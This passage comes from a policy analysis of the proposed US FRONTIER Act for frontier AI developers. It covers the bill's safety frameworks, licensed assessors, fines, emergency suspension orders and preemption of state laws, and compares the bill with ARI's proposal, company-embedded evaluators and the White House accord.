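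It is unclear how demanding the minimum would be, because the regulations only have to "address" each of the nine matters. It is also unclear whether developers could be fined for falling short of it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks as having to conform to the minimum requirements, but the section that creates the duty to publish a framework doesn't mention them, and the bill's fines apply to breaches of that section. A court might well read the duty and the minimum requirements together, but one extra line in the bill would remove the doubt.

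Some of the bill's definitions improve on California's. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon, even when a person directs the attack. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model both count as critical safety incidents, even if no one is hurt. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

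The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, which looks like a mistake. If better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations as dangerous as today's leading models, only Congress could bring it under the law.

#### Who would check

Alder and Birch would each hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as Illinois will require. Alder would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. The assessor would judge whether Alder's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models Alder uses only in-house. At least every six months, it would report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time.

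"Adequate" has an unusual meaning here. The safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the assessor expects Alder's model to bring benefits worth $20 billion a year, and puts the yearly chance that it helps cause a $500 billion catastrophe at one in 100:

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \$500\text{ billion} = \$5\text{ billion}$$

The benefits are four times the expected loss, so the model passes. Yet few people would accept a one per cent yearly chance of a disaster on that scale, and the people harmed would mostly not be the ones who benefited. Developers could also pass the test more easily by making optimistic sales forecasts. A fixed limit on risk, of the kind Koessler and colleagues discuss, would avoid both problems, though it would be just as hard to measure whether a model meets it.

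If the assessor finds a weakness, Alder has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it, and the assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill itself doesn't require Alder to fix the weakness, although the Under Secretary's rules could. Alder has to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so any decision to ignore the advice would at least be public.

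Fines reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Alder went a full year without publishing a framework, it could owe $365 million, or 3.65 per cent of its $10 billion annual revenue, slightly more than the EU's maximum of 3 per cent. A false statement made on a single day would bring a fine of at most $1 million. The bill penalises knowingly false statements in a scorecard, false information in a large developer's registration, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that a very large developer sends the government after an assessment. California's ban on false statements is wider in one respect, because it also covers what a company says about catastrophic risk elsewhere, such as in a blog post.

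#### Who could stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could take effect without warning if the Secretary decided there was no time to give it. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but it could go to court before a final order only on constitutional grounds. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them based on new evidence. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to prison.

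If Alder had to go 45 days without a model that brings in half its revenue, it would lose about $600 million, perhaps over a risk that turned out not to exist. The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk gives Alder little protection, since it requires only that the risk be "present or impending". ARI's proposed emergency order would also take effect at once, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That seems the better balance, because three days is long enough to switch a model off and prepare a case.

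The bill would give the government a power to block models, but it would also partly restrain what the government already does. According to ARI, the Trump administration is regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state its reasons and what the company must do to have it lifted.

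#### What would happen to state law

States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Laws that apply to businesses in general would remain in force, so California could still bring a case like its current one against OpenAI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules.

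The bill's override of state laws has no delayed start, but its duty to publish a framework begins a year after enactment. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rule a year before anything replaces it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the bill, calls displacing named state laws "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review.

The bill also has no protection for whistleblowers, as ARI points out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. An engineer could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, and nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it.

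### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that the same two sponsors released for comment in June. That draft covered topics from workforce training to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its three-year override of state laws, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), drew the most attention. Law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the override could reach all three state frontier laws.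 According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data, and industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft.

The sponsors then narrowed the override to catastrophic risk. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

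The rewrite also dropped some useful provisions. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft would have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It also authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another post on the bill, notes that the new text has none of these provisions and creates the Under Secretary in a single definition. The office would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and assessors, with no dedicated funding. I expect it would borrow heavily from what the companies already do.

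Senate negotiators have discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. A duty of care puts the burden of proof on the company, and it stays useful as methods improve because what counts as "reasonable" can become stricter. But Alder would not know in advance whether nine in ten was reasonable.

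Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Meanwhile, a rival bipartisan group in the House announced its own plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). CSIS warns that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope have often stopped bills.

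### What the companies and their critics want

ARI would give nearly every decision to the government. A regulator would set binding minimum standards for frameworks, drawing on what developers know, and could never reduce the public's safety margin. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the company. Private assessors could join them later, once an official certifies that enough capacity exists, but only to check whether a company follows its framework. The government would always decide whether the framework is good enough.

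ARI's plan is close to the opposite of the FRONTIER Act, which lets a private assessor decide how much risk the public should bear. ARI has the better argument in principle, because that decision is political. But its plan would be hard to staff. ARI admits that the government probably couldn't examine every developer continuously, and the plan needs federal experts whom Anthropic and OpenAI would also like to hire. If Congress funded the office as thinly as the FRONTIER Act does, government examination could be weaker than a well-paid private assessment.

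ARI would also require developers to file quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and to update them within four business days of any material change. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, which would presumably have required such an update. ARI would let a company satisfy a state rule by meeting a federal one that is at least as protective, but states could still demand more. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

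Anthropic has moved somewhat towards this view. Its earlier transparency proposal focused mainly on publication, but Amodei's November essay outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

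OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. Its proposal for compulsory safety documentation would still need someone to judge the documents. According to ARI, Google is also among the developers that have published a blueprint for federal law. In their own frameworks, however, all three companies leave the final decision to their own managers and boards, so the test of these proposals is whether the companies still support them when a bill gives that decision to someone else.

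### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

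The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also far simpler than judging a safety framework. If anything, that makes the result more worrying for AI, since a lenient judgement is harder to catch than a false reading.

The FRONTIER Act includes little of what worked in Gujarat. Alder would choose its own assessor and could look for the licensed firm known as the most lenient. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. It does let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a finding, which is similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

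An assessor would have a strong reason to be careful, because it would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But the bill removes another reason by barring lawsuits against assessors over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A company that lost $1 billion because an assessor was careless would have no claim. Supporters could reply that no firm would take the work if one mistake might bankrupt it. ARI suggests a compromise in which assessors get limited protection from lawsuits while the government examines the same risks itself, and less once the public depends on the private assessor.

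ARI borrows other parts of the Gujarat design too. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator runs, no assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and assessors would rotate. In the final phase, each developer would choose one assessor for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, that would prompt a review.

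#### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have already given assessors access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

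| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Assessor under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay | The company must publish the report within 30 days |
| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information | The company can redact; the government can see the full text and review disputed redactions |
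| **Basis** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law |

A bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR has neither advantage, so comparing it to a bank examiner makes the arrangement look better than it is. An assessor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access, and may soften a report to keep that access.

One case offers some evidence against this worry. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. This case doesn't settle the matter, particularly as the criticism did Anthropic little harm. A harder test would be a report that gave customers a reason to leave or regulators a reason to block a launch.

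Anthropic's terms look better than OpenAI's for readers who want to know what the assessors found, because a delay can matter as much as a redaction when a new model appears every few months. METR works with both companies, which helps it compare them but also shows how few organisations can do this work. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

### The White House accord

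The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is somewhere between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

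The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. It is still an improvement on the 2023 White House commitments, which had no dates. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask the six companies who their auditor is, and a company that can't name one will have broken its word. The government can also put pressure on companies that refuse if, as ARI claims, it already holds back releases based on its own criteria.

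However, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so an auditor could start work without knowing what to check. A company could also use that month to choose an auditor who shares its view of good controls. The later deadline matters more, because the standards could give auditors something to measure against other than the company's own promises.

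### The case against mandates

Cost matters least for the largest companies. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If its audits and assessments cost $20 million a year, they add 0.6 per cent to that spending. A company that has only just become large could be in trouble, because its revenue might be as little as $17 million a year, and a $5 million audit would use up about 30 per cent of it.

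A safety law can also protect incumbents this way. Alder might support the law partly because it can afford the cost and Birch may not be able to. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That accusation is worth taking seriously whenever a market leader asks for regulation. But the bill's heaviest duties fall only on companies of Alder's size, and basing audit fees on revenue would remove much of the remaining problem.

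The objection that rules go out of date is stronger. Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027. The rules for licensing assessors would be due by late August. If the first licence came on 1 January 2028, Alder would have until January 2029 to retain an assessor, whose first report could arrive as late as July. By then 28 months would have passed. At the UK institute's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, models could complete cyber tasks about 60 times as long:

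$$2^{28/4.7} \approx 62$$

The trend may not last that long, but if it does, any rule about particular tests will become outdated. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting required results, such as the share of dangerous requests that must fail, and leaving test methods to guidance that officials can change quickly. They could also start with government examiners, as ARI proposes, while the market for assessors develops. Even so, only the companies' own efforts could fill the gap in the first year or two.

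The heart surgeons were box-ticking when they improved the number the state published in ways that harmed some patients. An auditor who checks only whether Alder followed its own procedures could miss the same kind of trick. It helps to have someone judge whether those procedures are adequate, and to add surprise tests and a second assessor, because Alder can't prepare for everything. Some box-ticking is harmless, though, and requiring a company to state how many attempts it allowed each model is worthwhile.

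Forcing a company to speak raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment because they made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. American courts are generally more tolerant of rules that make a business state plain facts about its product. Test scores and the number of attempts look like plain facts, but safety frameworks also contain many opinions about which risks are acceptable, and these look more like the speech the court protected. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring more facts in public and sending more of the reasoning to regulators in confidence, though a court might still object.

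An office that held unredacted safety reports from every leading developer would be an excellent target for foreign spies. The FRONTIER Act limits who in government may read incident and risk reports, and exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, but neither rule protects the reports from hackers. Examiners could instead read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as auditors may have to under the bill. The same clause lets the company restrict auditors' note-taking, which protects its secrets but would make it harder to prove later what an auditor had seen.
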